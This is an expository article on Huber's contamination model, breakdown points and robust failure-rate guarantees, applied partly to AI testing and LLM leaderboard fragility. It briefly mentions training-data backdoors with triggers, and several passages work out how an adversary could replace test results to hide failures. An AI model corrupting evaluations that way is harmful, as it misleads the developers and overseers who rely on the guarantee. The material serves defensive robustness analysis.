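# Huber contamination and breakdown points for statistical performance guarantees

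## Statistical guarantees and the contamination model

A statistical guarantee is a claim about how a system will behave on unseen inputs, with a bound on the probability that the claim is false. For example, a guarantee might state that a filter fails on at most 5% of inputs, at 95% confidence. These guarantees are based on a sample and assume that every point in it comes from the same source as future inputs. Robust statistics deals with samples for which this assumption is only approximately true. Its basic model is Huber's 1964 contamination model, in which a share ε of the data may come from any source. Its best-known measure is the breakdown point, roughly the smallest share of bad data that can make a result worthless.

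Suppose developers test a system on 10,000 inputs and it fails on 200, an observed failure rate of 2%. The system must fail on no more than 5% of the inputs it meets in use, a ceiling denoted τ. The observed rate is well below τ, but another 10,000 inputs would have given a somewhat different count, so the developers need an upper limit on the true rate.

### The limit when all the data are clean

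The usual assumption is that the test inputs are independent and identically distributed. Independent means that one draw carries no information about another, so ten thousand near-copies of one input would not be independent. Identically distributed means that every input comes from the same distribution. Here that is the clean distribution P, and the guarantee is about P. The true failure rate under P is p, and the observed rate of 2% is p̂.

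Wassily Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 limits how far p can lie above p̂. For any λ > 0, the event p − p̂ ≥ t is the same event as exp(λ(p − p̂)) ≥ exp(λt), and Markov's inequality caps its probability at exp(−λt) times the expected value of exp(λ(p − p̂)). Independence allows that expected value to split into n factors, one per input. Each outcome lies between 0 and 1, which keeps each factor below exp(λ²/8n²), and the product below exp(λ²/8n). The choice λ = 4nt then makes the bound as small as it can be:

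Pr(p − p̂ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 with n = 10,000 gives t = √(ln 20 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0122. The one-sided 95% limit is therefore about 3.2%. By the same calculation, the system could have failed 377 times and still passed.

A tighter limit uses the fact that the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. It is the largest failure rate p at which a count of 200 or fewer still has probability 5%, which is about 2.25%. Hoeffding's limit is looser because it must hold for outcomes as variable as a fair coin flip, with variance 0.25, while a failure that happens 2% of the time has variance of about 0.02. For both limits, 95% confidence means that over many repetitions of the whole test, the limit would fall below the true rate at most one time in twenty.

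Both calculations account only for random sampling error. Using four times as many test inputs would halve Hoeffding's margin, but if some of the inputs came from a source other than P, a larger test would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

### Where bad data enter

Bad data can reach the system at three points, and they do different damage at each.

A bad share ε_train of the training data alters the system itself. A later test on clean inputs still measures the altered system correctly, so the 2.25% limit holds. The test cannot detect behaviour that no clean input sets off, such as a backdoor, which an adversary plants through poisoned training examples and which appears only when the input contains a trigger.

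A share ε_test of bad points in the test or calibration data makes the measurement unreliable. Developers hold out calibration data to set a threshold or the size of a prediction set. The system's performance may be unchanged, but a wrong label can make a failure look like a success, and p̂ no longer estimates p.

If a share ε_deploy of deployment inputs is bad, the measurement is still sound for the inputs that were tested, but the rate that matters is the one on deployment inputs. ε_test and ε_deploy can easily be very different, for example when the test set is carefully curated and the service is open to the public.

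### Huber's mixture

Peter Huber, a Swiss statistician, described all such situations with one formula. Let H be a contaminating distribution and ε the contaminated share. The data then come from the mixture

Q = (1 − ε)P + εH.

The formula describes contaminated sampling, in which each point is drawn independently from P with probability 1 − ε or from H with probability ε. The statistician sees the points but not which distribution each came from. The number of bad points, those drawn from H, in a sample of size n is therefore binomial with mean εn. For ε = 1% and n = 10,000, the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is about 10, so most samples contain between 80 and 120 bad points. *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out that the model fixes only the expected number of bad points and sets no hard cap on the actual number.

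The lecture notes *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) define the contamination neighbourhood of P as the set of all mixtures Q = (1 − ε)P + εH, where H can be any distribution. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) also lets an adversary choose H with knowledge of P and of the statistician's algorithm. If P has mean zero, the mean of Q is ε times the mean of H, which can be any number.

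The model lets H be arbitrary because errors in data seldom have a describable source. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, listed measuring blunders, misplaced decimal points, copying mistakes, the accidental measurement of a member of another population, and cases in which "something went wrong". Restricting H would make the guarantee depend on an assumption about errors that nobody has seen. Hampel also collected figures on how common such errors are. One engineer put "wild shots" in engineering data at about 10%. Industrial data sets usually had error rates from under 1% to 20%, a spot check of clinical records found 8 to 12%, and a comparison of seismogram readings found 5% certain errors and another 2% suspected. He concluded that 5 to 10% wrong values seemed to be the rule. This evidence is a good reason not to assume ε = 0, but it is half a century old and partly anecdotal (the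 clinical figure came from a remark at a meeting), so it can't reliably be used to estimate ε in a data set today.

Because Huber's model allows any H, its guarantees must cover a worst case that may be far worse than anything that occurs. Much stronger guarantees may be possible when more is known about the outliers. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) covers a less adversarial kind of outlier in regression, for which estimates still converge to the truth when most of the data are outliers. No method can do that in general under Huber's model, because P and H can be swapped in the formula once ε reaches one half.

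### Replaced points and total variation distance

Huber's model assumes that bad points replace clean ones at random, regardless of the clean values. It therefore does not cover a test rig that crashes on hard inputs and silently drops them.

A wider set of distributions, the total variation ball, covers such cases. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event A. For a mixture, Q(A) − P(A) equals ε(H(A) − P(A)), which is at most ε in absolute value, so the total variation ball of radius ε around P contains the whole contamination neighbourhood. The ball is larger because, as *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) explains, Huber's adversary may add probability mass but not subtract it. A mixture must satisfy Q(A) ≥ (1 − ε)P(A) for every event A, while a member of the ball need only satisfy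 Q(A) ≥ P(A) − ε.

Suppose an event has probability 2% under P and ε is 1%. Under a mixture its probability lies between 1.98% and 2.98%, and in the total variation ball it lies between 1% and 3%. The upper ends almost agree, but the lower ends do not. When the event is a failure, the lower end is the dangerous one, because the test then shows fewer failures than P would produce.

Corrupted sampling is the finite-sample counterpart. An adversary inspects n points drawn from P and replaces up to εn of them with whatever he likes. Statisticians call this strong contamination, and learning theorists call it nasty noise. According to *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024), this adversary, unlike Huber's, sees the sample before he acts and can remove points as well as add them. In the test of 10,000 inputs, an adversary with a 1% budget could find 100 of the 200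 failures and replace each with a success. Under contaminated sampling with the same ε, the bad points would overwrite about two of the failures on average. Corrupted sampling can also be described with a total variation ball, centered on the clean sample's empirical distribution instead of P, because changing at most εn of the n points moves the empirical distribution by at most ε.

### When the adversary commits

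The two powers are separate, and the literature covers most combinations of them. An adversary is oblivious if he must choose his changes before the sample is drawn, and adaptive if he sees the sample first.

| Model | When the adversary commits | What he may do | Bad points among n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber's mixture | before sampling | add independent draws from one H | binomial, mean εn |
| Total variation ball | before sampling | add and remove | mean at most εn |
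| Malicious noise | point by point, knowing only the earlier points | add | binomial, mean εn |
| Adaptive addition | after seeing the clean points | add | at most εn |
| Corrupted sampling | after seeing the sample | replace | at most εn |

An adaptive adversary is at least as powerful as his oblivious counterpart. The proof, which *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) sketches, is a coupling argument. If Q lies within total variation ε of P, one can draw pairs of points, the first from P and the second from Q, that differ with probability at most ε. A sample from Q is then a sample from P with roughly an ε share of its points changed, and an adaptive adversary could have made those changes himself. (The share can come out slightly above ε by chance, which a full proof has to deal with.)

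How much more powerful the adaptive adversary is than the oblivious one was an open question until 2024. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) proves that any algorithm that withstands the oblivious adversary can be modified to withstand the adaptive one almost as well. If the algorithm needs n points, the modified procedure collects a much larger sample of m points and runs the algorithm on n of them, chosen at random. This works because a small random part of a large corrupted sample behaves much like independent draws from a distribution that was itself chosen at random. A coin example shows why the distribution must be random. Let P be a fair coin and let the adversary change half of the points. He flips whichever face is rarer, so the statistician receives all zeros or all ones, each with probability one half. No single distribution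 produces such data from independent draws, but a random choice between two distributions does.

The paper's bound on m grows with the fourth power of n. For n = 10,000 that is 10¹⁶ before the other factors, so a tester can't apply the theorem directly at that scale. Some increase in m is unavoidable. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to estimate how many of M possible values a uniform distribution uses while an adversary deletes points. About √M samples suffice against the oblivious adversary, up to logarithmic factors, but about M are necessary against the adaptive one. With a million possible values, that is roughly a thousand samples compared with roughly a million.

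The theorem also pairs adversaries only if they make the same kind of change to the data. In this sense, corrupted sampling is equivalent to the total variation ball but not to Huber's mixture, and an adversary who can delete failures still has an advantage over one who can only add points. Anyone who reports a test result therefore has to decide whether the source of the contamination could have seen the data and whether it could have removed any.

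### From Tukey to Hampel

Huber's model addressed a problem that John Tukey had posed in 1960. Tukey mixed a standard normal distribution with a small share ε of a normal distribution three times as wide, and worked out how the standard estimators performed. As Hampel retells it, at ε = 0.1 the sample mean has an efficiency of about 70%, which means that the best estimator would reach the same precision with about 70% of the data. A second result concerned an old dispute between Ronald Fisher and Arthur Eddington over how to measure spread. Fisher had shown that for exactly normal data the mean absolute deviation is only 88% as efficient as the standard deviation. In Tukey's mixture, a contaminated share of 0.0018 is enough to make the mean absolute deviation more efficient, and nobody would notice fewer than two slightly wild points in a thousand.

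Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, notes that the ingredients were older. Simon Newcomb had used mixtures of normals to model measurement errors in 1886. In Huber's account, Tukey saw that some classical procedures are excessively sensitive to deviations that look negligible. Huber had come across Tukey's unpublished papers in the coffee room of the Berkeley statistics department, and according to Stigler (2010), he did the work that led to his 1964 paper during a fellowship year there.

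Tukey had studied one particular contaminating distribution. Huber let H vary and looked for the estimator with the best worst-case performance. For his main theorem he assumed H was symmetric, so that the centre of the data stayed well defined. The resulting estimator treats observations near the centre as the mean does and limits the influence of those further out to a cap that depends on ε. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credited Huber's paper with the first general mathematical definitions of what it means for a model to be approximately valid.

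In his 1968 Berkeley thesis and *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (1971), Frank Hampel replaced the mixture with a neighbourhood based on the Prokhorov distance, under which two distributions are close if one can turn the first into the second by moving most points slightly and a few points anywhere. This neighbourhood includes rounding errors, which total variation distance counts as heavily as gross errors. In *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, Hampel (2005) called Huber's model too narrow in theory but held that it captures the most important deviations and that its solutions also work well in the more general setting. The thesis also introduced the breakdown point, which marks how far the data can stray from the model before an estimate can move without bound.

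## The breakdown point

Hampel introduced the breakdown point to complement another tool from his thesis, the influence function, which measures how much an estimate changes when a tiny amount of contamination appears at a single value. Like a derivative, the influence function gives a linear approximation of the damage from a small share of bad data, and this approximation is only good up to some distance from the model. In his 2005 account, Hampel recalled that the simplest indication of this distance he could think of was the nearest pole, the point at which the estimate goes to infinity. He credited Joseph Hodges, who wrote in 1967 about the "tolerance of extreme values", with a similar intuition.

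### Two definitions

Let T(P) be the value of an estimate when one computes it from the whole distribution P instead of from a sample. For the mean, T(P) is the expected value. Hampel's definition is asymptotic, which means that it deals with whole distributions, the limit of ever larger samples. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, write it as

ε* = inf{ε > 0 : sup |T(Q) − T(P)| = ∞},

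where the supremum runs over all distributions Q whose distance from P is less than ε. Hampel used the Prokhorov distance. If Q ranges over the contamination neighbourhood instead, ε* is the smallest contaminated share at which some choice of H can push the estimate beyond all bounds. The mean has a breakdown point of 0, because any positive share of H can move it without limit. The median has a breakdown point of one half.

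In 1983 David Donoho and Huber gave a simpler definition for a finite sample. The replacement version uses corrupted sampling, and the breakdown point is the smallest k/n at which changing k of the n points can move the estimate without bound. In the addition version the adversary adds m points to the original n, and the breakdown point is the smallest m/(n + m) at which this can happen. Hampel saw no need for a general finite-sample definition because he thought different problems require different ones.

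### Eleven points by hand

Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, use a sample of eleven values, which in order are

1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 1.6, 1.7, 1.8, 1.9.

The mean of the 11 points is about 1.42. If someone types 190 instead of 1.9, the mean becomes 18.5. Changing one point by 11c moves the mean by c, so one bad point can move the mean arbitrarily far, and the mean's breakdown point is 1/11.

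The median is the sixth value, 1.3. Suppose an adversary replaces five points with huge numbers. The six remaining original points fill the first six places, and the median is the largest of them, which is at most 1.9. If the adversary uses hugely negative numbers instead, the median is at least 1.0. With six replacements, the adversary can make the median any number. The median's breakdown point is therefore 6/11.

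A trimmed mean lies in between. Dropping the two lowest and two highest values and averaging the other seven gives 1.4. Trimming removes two huge values but not a third, so the breakdown point is 3/11.

In the addition version the mean breaks down at 1/12, this trimmed mean at 3/14 and the median at 11/22. (With ten added points the sample has 21 values and its median is still an original point. With eleven, the median is the average of an original point and a bad one.)

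An estimate of spread also breaks down if it falls to zero, because analysts often divide by it. The median absolute deviation is the median distance of the points from their median, which is 0.2 here. Davies and Gather replace the 1.0 with 1.3, already the most common value in the sample. Six of the eleven points are now identical, so the median distance is zero, and a single replacement has broken the estimate. Without repeated values, five replacements would be necessary. The asymptotic breakdown point of this estimate also depends on the distance used in the definition. At a distribution without repeated values, it is 1/4 under the Kolmogorov distance, which compares probabilities only on half-lines, and 1/2 under the Kuiper distance, which compares them on intervals.

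### Why one half is the limit

An estimate is translation-equivariant if adding a constant c to every data point adds c to the estimate. The mean, the median and the trimmed mean all have this property. Replacing six out of eleven data points can move any translation-equivariant estimate arbitrarily far.

Let x be any sample of eleven points, and let y be x with c added to the last six. Subtracting c from every point of y gives z, which has the same last six points as x and the first five shifted by −c. An adversary who can replace six points could therefore turn x into either y or z. By equivariance, T(y) − T(z) = c, so at least one of T(y) and T(z) is at least |c|/2 away from T(x). Since c can be arbitrarily large, the adversary can move the estimate without bound.

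For n points, the same argument works with (n + 1)/2 replacements, rounded down, so the bound tends to one half as n grows. In the asymptotic version, H is a copy of P shifted by c, and at ε = 1/2 swapping P and H leaves the mixture unchanged.

### What the limit depends on

Davies and Gather point out that the proof needs equivariance and that without it the limit disappears. Contamination cannot move an estimate that always returns zero, so its breakdown point is 1. They also give a more reasonable example, a least-squares estimate clipped to the range from −n to n, where n is the sample size. Contamination cannot push it outside that range, so its breakdown point is also 1, and because the range widens as the sample grows, the estimate still converges to the truth on clean data. They wrote that they knew of no situation without equivariance in which anyone could show that the highest breakdown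 point of a reasonable class of estimates was below 1.

Their second criticism is that the concept is fragile even with equivariance. Consider the six points 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5 + λ, 1.8 + λ and 1.3 + λ, where λ is very large. The last three points are an exact copy of the first three, shifted by λ, so every translation-equivariant estimate must break down. If 1.5 + λ is changed to 1.51 + λ, the two clusters have different spacing, and one can construct an equivariant estimate that uses this difference to stay with the original cluster. The median breaks down in both cases. Davies and Gather conclude that the median has some further property, not yet identified, that makes a breakdown point of one half a good description of its behaviour.

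Hampel replied that his definition contains nothing about equivariance and that he had been thinking of correlation coefficients, for which equivariance does not hold. He also thought that the second example ignored rounding. A change of 0.01 turns one sample into the other, so he guessed that the special estimate would have a breakdown point of only 0.005 under the Prokhorov distance. In another published reply, Xuming He (2005) accepted that the clipped estimate was mathematically legitimate but said that it violated the spirit of the definition. When someone claims a breakdown point of 1, he usually suspects that the concept has been misapplied.

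In a third reply, Genton and Lucas (2005) proposed a new definition, which counts an estimate as broken when contamination leaves it with only a few possible values, whatever the clean data are. Davies and Gather answered with an example from life insurance in their *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and Groups"* (2005). If the law forced German insurers to assume that men live to 75, this constant would have a breakdown point of 0 under the new definition, yet the insurers would do reasonably well with it. A constant of 65 would ruin them because it is much further from how long men actually live.

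The insurance example is a good argument that the size of the error is what matters. But it also counts against the classical definition, under which only an infinite error is a breakdown. A clipped estimate from 10,000 points can be wrong by thousands without breaking down in this sense. Davies and Gather had defended the use of infinity, arguing that a large finite number would destroy the definition's simplicity, but a guarantee with a stated margin requires the finite number.

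### How wrong an estimate can be before it breaks

The maximum-bias curve gives the largest error at each contaminated share:

b(ε) = sup |T((1 − ε)P + εH) − T(P)|,

where the supremum is over all H. The breakdown point is the share at which b becomes infinite.

For the median of a unit normal distribution one can work out the curve by hand. The adversary does the most damage by putting all of H far to the right. Only the clean part then contributes probability below any ordinary value m, so Q has probability (1 − ε)Φ(m) below m, where Φ is the normal distribution function. The median is the m at which this equals one half, which gives

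b(ε) = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))).

No H can do worse, because Q always has at least (1 − ε)Φ(m) of its probability below m.

An adversary who can also remove clean points can bias the median more. Within a total variation ball, the adversary can move the lowest ε of the probability far to the right. The median m then solves Φ(m) − ε = 1/2, so the worst bias is Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε).

| Bad share ε | Worst bias, Huber's mixture | Worst bias, total variation ball |
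|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| 5% | 0.066 | 0.126 |
| 10% | 0.140 | 0.253 |
| 25% | 0.431 | 0.674 |
| 40% | 0.967 | 1.282 |
| 49% | 2.06 | 2.33 |

Bias is measured in standard deviations of the clean data. At small contamination shares, an adversary who can also remove points can cause nearly twice as much bias. Even 1% contamination can matter in a large sample. The median of 10,000 clean points has a standard error of about 0.0125, and the worst bias at 1% contamination is about as large. With a million points, the standard error would be ten times smaller but the worst bias would be the same.

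Hampel's rule of thumb was that the linear approximation from the influence function seemed to be very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still quite usable somewhat beyond half of it. This is a little generous for the median's bias. The approximation has slope √(π/2), or about 1.25, so it gives 0.157 at ε = 12.5%, where the true value is 0.180, and 0.313 at ε = 25%, where the true value is 0.431.

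### The threshold breakdown point

Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, replace infinity with a number chosen by the user. For a sample x of n points and a threshold η > 0, they define

BP_η = (1/n) × the smallest m for which changing m points can move the estimate by at least η.

As η goes to infinity this becomes the replacement breakdown point of Donoho and Huber. The reverse question is how far the estimate can move if m points change, and they call the answer the m-sensitivity. It is a maximum-bias curve for the sample at hand. For the eleven points above it looks like this:

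| Points replaced | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | 0.09 | 0 |
| 2 | no limit | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 3 | no limit | no limit | 0.40 |
| 4 | no limit | no limit | 0.50 |
| 5 | no limit | no limit | 0.60 |
| 6 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

With two bad points, the median can move almost twice as far as the trimmed mean, although the median's breakdown point is twice as high. This happens because the median crosses the gap in the data between 1.3 and 1.6 in one step. Someone confident that at most two of the eleven points are bad would do better with the trimmed mean.

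This supports Huber's remark in 2002 that uncritical insistence on a breakdown point close to 50% is just as foolish as uncritical use of a procedure whose breakdown point is below 5%. He thought that Tukey's emphasis on heavy-tailed data, together with his own 1983 paper with Donoho, had led some people to attach too much importance to high breakdown points in regression. Xuming He also saw no good reason, in most cases, to aim for the highest possible value, because a procedure must also be precise on clean data and stable under small changes. On clean normal data, for example, the median is only about 64% as efficient as the mean. Davies and Gather were more favourable, writing in their rejoinder that programs for high-breakdown methods are readily available, take almost no resources to run and deserve routine use. These views are compatible if the analyst uses a high-breakdown method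 to check for outliers and does not rely on it for the final estimate.

Ke and Avella Medina derive an exact formula for M-estimators, the class that Huber introduced in 1964. An M-estimate θ̂ solves Σψ(xᵢ − θ̂) = 0 for some function ψ that sets how strongly each point pulls. The mean has ψ(u) = u, the median has ψ(u) equal to the sign of u, and Huber's estimator has ψ(u) = u up to a cap. Suppose ψ never decreases. To push the estimate up by η, the adversary's best move is to take the m smallest points, which pull down hardest, and send them to plus infinity, where each pulls up with the full force ψ(∞). He succeeds if

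Σ ψ(x₍ᵢ₎ − θ̂ − η) + m ψ(∞) ≥ 0,

where the sum is over the n − m largest points. There is a mirror-image condition for pushing the estimate down, and n × BP_η is the smallest m that satisfies either one.

Moving the median of the eleven points from 1.3 to 1.6 takes two replacements. With one, the six remaining points below 1.6 contribute −6, the three above it +3 and the replaced point +1, for a total of −2, which is too low. A second replacement brings the total to 0, which is enough. Hence BP_η is 2/11 at η = 0.3. For the mean, ψ(∞) is infinite, so one replacement is enough for every η. *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* (Huber, 1984) had shown that the ordinary breakdown point is one half for every estimator whose ψ is symmetric, bounded and nondecreasing. The threshold version can distinguish between these estimators.

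The formula assumes that the scale of the data is known. If the analyst estimates the scale from the same contaminated sample, Ke and Avella Medina can only give upper and lower bounds. In their simulations with 1,000 points, samples with heavier tails tended to have smaller threshold breakdown points. They also prove that, for M-estimators with a smooth enough bounded ψ, the m-sensitivity converges to a population maximum-bias curve as the sample grows. Because their adversary replaces points, this curve gives the maximum bias over the total variation ball, not over Huber's mixture. A bootstrap that repeats the calculation with random weights on the data gives confidence intervals for the curve.

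### When contamination reverses a test

Contamination can reverse the result of a hypothesis test, but it can't send the result to infinity, because a test has only two possible results. Xuming He, Douglas Simpson and Stephen Portnoy studied the breakdown of tests in 1990, and Zhang gave a version for the observed sample in 1996. Ke and Avella Medina build on both. If the test rejects the null hypothesis, its rejection breakdown point is the smallest share of points that someone must change to make it stop rejecting. If it does not reject, its acceptance breakdown point is the smallest share that someone must change to make it reject.

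Many tests reject when a confidence interval excludes the null value. To reverse such a test, the adversary has to push one end of the interval across that value by moving the estimate or changing the standard error. The m-sensitivities of the estimate and the standard error therefore bound the test's breakdown point, and the bound is exact if the standard error is fixed in advance. In simulations with normal data, the rejection breakdown point was smallest when the true effect was near zero and rose as the effect grew.

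In the test of 10,000 inputs, for example, the system failed 200 times and would have passed with up to 377 failures. An adversary would have to turn 178 successes into failures, or 1.78% of the results, to reverse the verdict.

Ke and Avella Medina apply the method to a small trial of whether calcium lowers blood pressure, in which 10 African-American men took calcium and 11 took a placebo. The test did not reject the hypothesis of no difference. Huber's estimator has the highest possible breakdown point, but changing a single observation was enough to make a one-sided test based on it reject at the 5% level, even when the change could also affect the standard error. One observation is a tenth of the smaller group and just under 5% of all the men. At the stricter 0.1% level, no single change could produce a rejection, and the upper end of the 95% bootstrap interval also stayed below the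 threshold. The estimates themselves broke down completely when five observations were changed, which is half of the smaller group.

### Two votes at the top of a ranking

Rankings of language models can be even more sensitive. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a model with score θᵢ beats a model with score θⱼ with probability 1/(1 + exp(θⱼ − θᵢ)). Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal changes the ranking.

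Trying every subset of votes would take far too long, so the method gives each vote a weight, uses the influence function to estimate how the gap between two models changes as that weight falls to zero, and removes the votes with the largest effect. It then refits the ranking model without those votes to check that the order changes. Each reported change is therefore certain, but the search may have missed a smaller set of votes that would also change the order.

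In a historical set of 57,477 votes, removing two was enough to change the leader. That is 0.0035% of the votes. The two leading models were both previews of GPT-4, and the removed votes were defeats of one of them by models ranked 43rd and 45th. (The paper is inconsistent about which preview led at first. Most of its text has GPT-4-0125-preview in front, and this must be right, because removing defeats of GPT-4-1106-preview can only help that model.)

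Other rankings were harder to change. It took 28 of 29,845 votes on Vision Arena (0.09%), 18 of 10,501 on Webdev Arena (0.17%) and 92 of 3,355 on MT-bench (2.7%). MT-bench uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, which may explain its higher percentage. The counts and percentages mostly agree, but one entry for MT-bench with a language model as judge lists 40 of 2,400 votes as 4%, when it is 1.67%.

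Removing two votes changed the leader mainly because the top models were nearly tied. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. The website also publishes a ranking in which models with overlapping confidence intervals share a place. Changing the top group in that ranking still required removing only 29 votes, or about 0.05%. The ranking's bootstrap intervals account for random variation between samples, so they would not reveal that a few votes decided the result.

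Replacing a defeat with a win removes evidence against a model and adds evidence for it, so an adversary who can replace votes should need no more of them than one who can only drop them. Dropping votes is closer to Huber's model in reverse. If two of the observed votes were contamination, the remaining votes would be the clean sample, and the study shows that this sample could have had a different leader. It gives no evidence that the two votes were bad.

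### The breakdown share of a guarantee

A failure rate also needs its own definition of breakdown. It always lies between 0 and 1, so under the classical definition no contamination can break an estimate of it. In their rejoinder, Davies and Gather suggest choosing which values count as breakdown and finding the smallest share of bad data that can drive the estimate to one of them. In the test of 10,000 inputs, an adversary must change 200 results, or 2%, to bring the observed failure rate to 0, and 98% to bring it to 1. Neither figure shows whether the system still meets its 5% ceiling.

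The breakdown share of a guarantee is the smallest share of bad data at which the guaranteed statement can be false or becomes uninformative. A guarantee is occasionally wrong even on clean data, so "false" here means that the statement fails more often than its stated confidence allows.

Both conditions, falsehood and emptiness, are necessary. If falsehood were the only criterion, a procedure that always reports "this system fails on at most 100% of inputs" would never break down, like the estimate that always returns zero. A procedure that ignores contamination always reports a definite limit, so it would never break down if emptiness were the only criterion. Xuming He similarly thought it reasonable to say that a classifier breaks down once it does no better than a random guess.

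The breakdown point depends on where the bad data enter and on what the adversary can do, so a single guarantee can have different breakdown points for ε_train, ε_test and ε_deploy. If a guarantee caps the failure rate at τ, its breakdown point for corrupted test data can't be much higher than τ, because an adversary who can corrupt slightly more than that share of the data can erase every failure of a system whose failure rate is just above τ. A prediction set with coverage 1 − α can become infinitely large once the bad share of its calibration data exceeds α.

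## Failure-rate bounds when a share of test or deployment inputs is bad

A system can pass a clean test and still exceed its ceiling in use, because some of the inputs it meets there come from H instead of P. Let R be its failure rate under P and h its failure rate under H. A deployed input comes from H with probability ε (short here for ε_deploy), so the failure rate in use is

(1 − ε)R + εh.

h is unknown but at most 1, so the worst-case failure rate in use is (1 − ε)R + ε. If the system always fails on at least one input, some H attains this bound. With R at 2% and 1% of inputs bad, the failure rate in use is at most 2.98%.

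Setting the worst case equal to the ceiling τ and solving for ε gives the breakdown share:

ε = (τ − R)/(1 − R).

For τ = 5% and R = 2%, the breakdown share is 3/98, or 3.06%. But the developers don't know R exactly, and the test gives them only an upper limit on it. Replacing R with the exact binomial limit of 2.25% gives a breakdown share of 2.8%, and replacing it with Hoeffding's limit of 3.2% gives 1.8%.

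The breakdown share cannot exceed τ, and it equals τ only if the system never fails on clean inputs. Strict ceilings therefore tolerate very little contamination. A promise of at most one failure in 10,000 uses can be false once more than one input in 10,000 is bad, even if the system never fails on the rest. If the system failed on at most 30% of bad inputs, the breakdown share in the example would rise to 3/28, or 10.7%. But H would then no longer be arbitrary, and the developers would need evidence for the 30%.

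The calculation changes little if deployment can also lose easy inputs, as in a total variation ball. The worst case is then R + ε and the breakdown share is exactly 3%. (A limit on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between clean and deployed inputs would give a different worst case for the same 2%.)

### Losses without a maximum

A failure rate counts every failure equally. Suppose instead that each use has a loss in dollars, with mean μ on clean inputs and maximum M. If a share ε of inputs is bad, the worst-case mean loss is (1 − ε)μ + εM, which reaches the ceiling τ at the breakdown share (τ − μ)/(M − μ). With a clean mean of $2 per use and a ceiling of $5, the breakdown share is 0.3% if the maximum loss is $1,000 and three in a million if it is $1 million. If the loss has no maximum, the breakdown share is zero, for the same reason that the sample mean has a breakdown point of zero.

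Developers can reduce the effect of bad inputs on the mean loss by capping the loss, for example by limiting how much money a payment system can move without human approval. They can also promise a percentile instead of a mean, such as a loss below L in at least 95% of uses. If a share ε of inputs is bad, the probability of a loss below L in use is at least (1 − ε) times the probability on clean inputs. To guarantee 95% in use, the clean probability must therefore be at least 0.95/(1 − ε). That is about 96% at ε = 1%, and the requirement becomes impossible to meet once ε exceeds 5%. A percentile guarantee does not limit the losses in the remaining 5% of uses.

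### Bad points in the test data

Now suppose that deployment is clean but some test inputs are bad. The developers observe a failure rate q under Q, but the guarantee is about the rate p under P. In *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski (1992) worked out which clean rates are compatible with a given q when the analyst knows an upper limit ε (now short for ε_test) on the bad share.

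Under contaminated sampling, q = (1 − ε)p + εh, and therefore p = (q − εh)/(1 − ε). Letting h run from 0 to 1 gives

(q − ε)/(1 − ε) ≤ p ≤ q/(1 − ε),

where any part of the interval below 0 or above 1 drops out. For q = 2% and ε = 1%, the clean rate lies between 1.01% and 2.02%. At the upper end none of the bad points is a failure, so all the observed failures come from the 99% of points that are clean.

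Horowitz and Manski's corrupted sampling allows the chance of an error to depend on the clean value. Each bad point then has a visible result and a hidden one, which is the result the test would have recorded without the error. Up to a share ε of the visible failures may be false, and up to a share ε of the hidden results may be failures. This gives

q − ε ≤ p ≤ q + ε,

or 1% to 3% in the example. It is the range that a total variation ball of radius ε around Q allows.

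We cannot narrow either interval without another assumption, because for every rate inside it, some combination of clean data and errors would produce exactly the observed data. Both intervals also hold for any smaller bad share, so an upper limit on ε is enough.

These formulas treat q as known. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (Cho, Luo and Gao, 2025), which mainly covers the harder case of unknown ε, gives an argument that also accounts for random error. Under contaminated sampling, each test point fails with probability at least (1 − ε)p, so the number of failures tends to be at least as large as a binomial count with that rate. The developers can therefore divide the exact binomial limit of 2.25% by 0.99 to get 2.27%.

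### Adding passes and removing failures

The upper ends of the two intervals look similar at ε = 1%, but they reach the 5% ceiling τ at very different breakdown shares. Under contaminated sampling, the upper end q/(1 − ε) reaches τ at ε = 1 − q/τ, which is 60%. Under corrupted sampling, the breakdown share is τ − q, or 3%.

Suppose a system fails on 5% of clean inputs and someone wants a test of 10,000 inputs to show a failure rate of only 2%. The clean sample would contain about 500 failures, so about 300 of them must be replaced with passes. A person who can choose which results to change needs to replace only those 300, or 3% of the data. If the replacements fall at random, only about one in twenty lands on a failure, so hiding 300 failures takes about 6,000 replacements, or 60% of the data.

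A breakdown share above one half is consistent with the limit for translation-equivariant estimates, because that limit applies to estimates, which have to stay close to the truth on both sides. The guarantee needs only an upper bound. In the example, when 60% of the points may be bad, the clean rate can be anything from 0 to 5%, so a single estimate of it would mean little, but the rate is still no higher than 5%.

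The 3% figure is usually safer. Test errors are often related to input difficulty, as with the rig that crashes on hard inputs. Graders are also more likely to mislabel an ambiguous answer than a clear one. Using the 60% figure requires an argument that errors are unrelated to the results, for example that a faulty disk damaged records at random.

### A documented bad share

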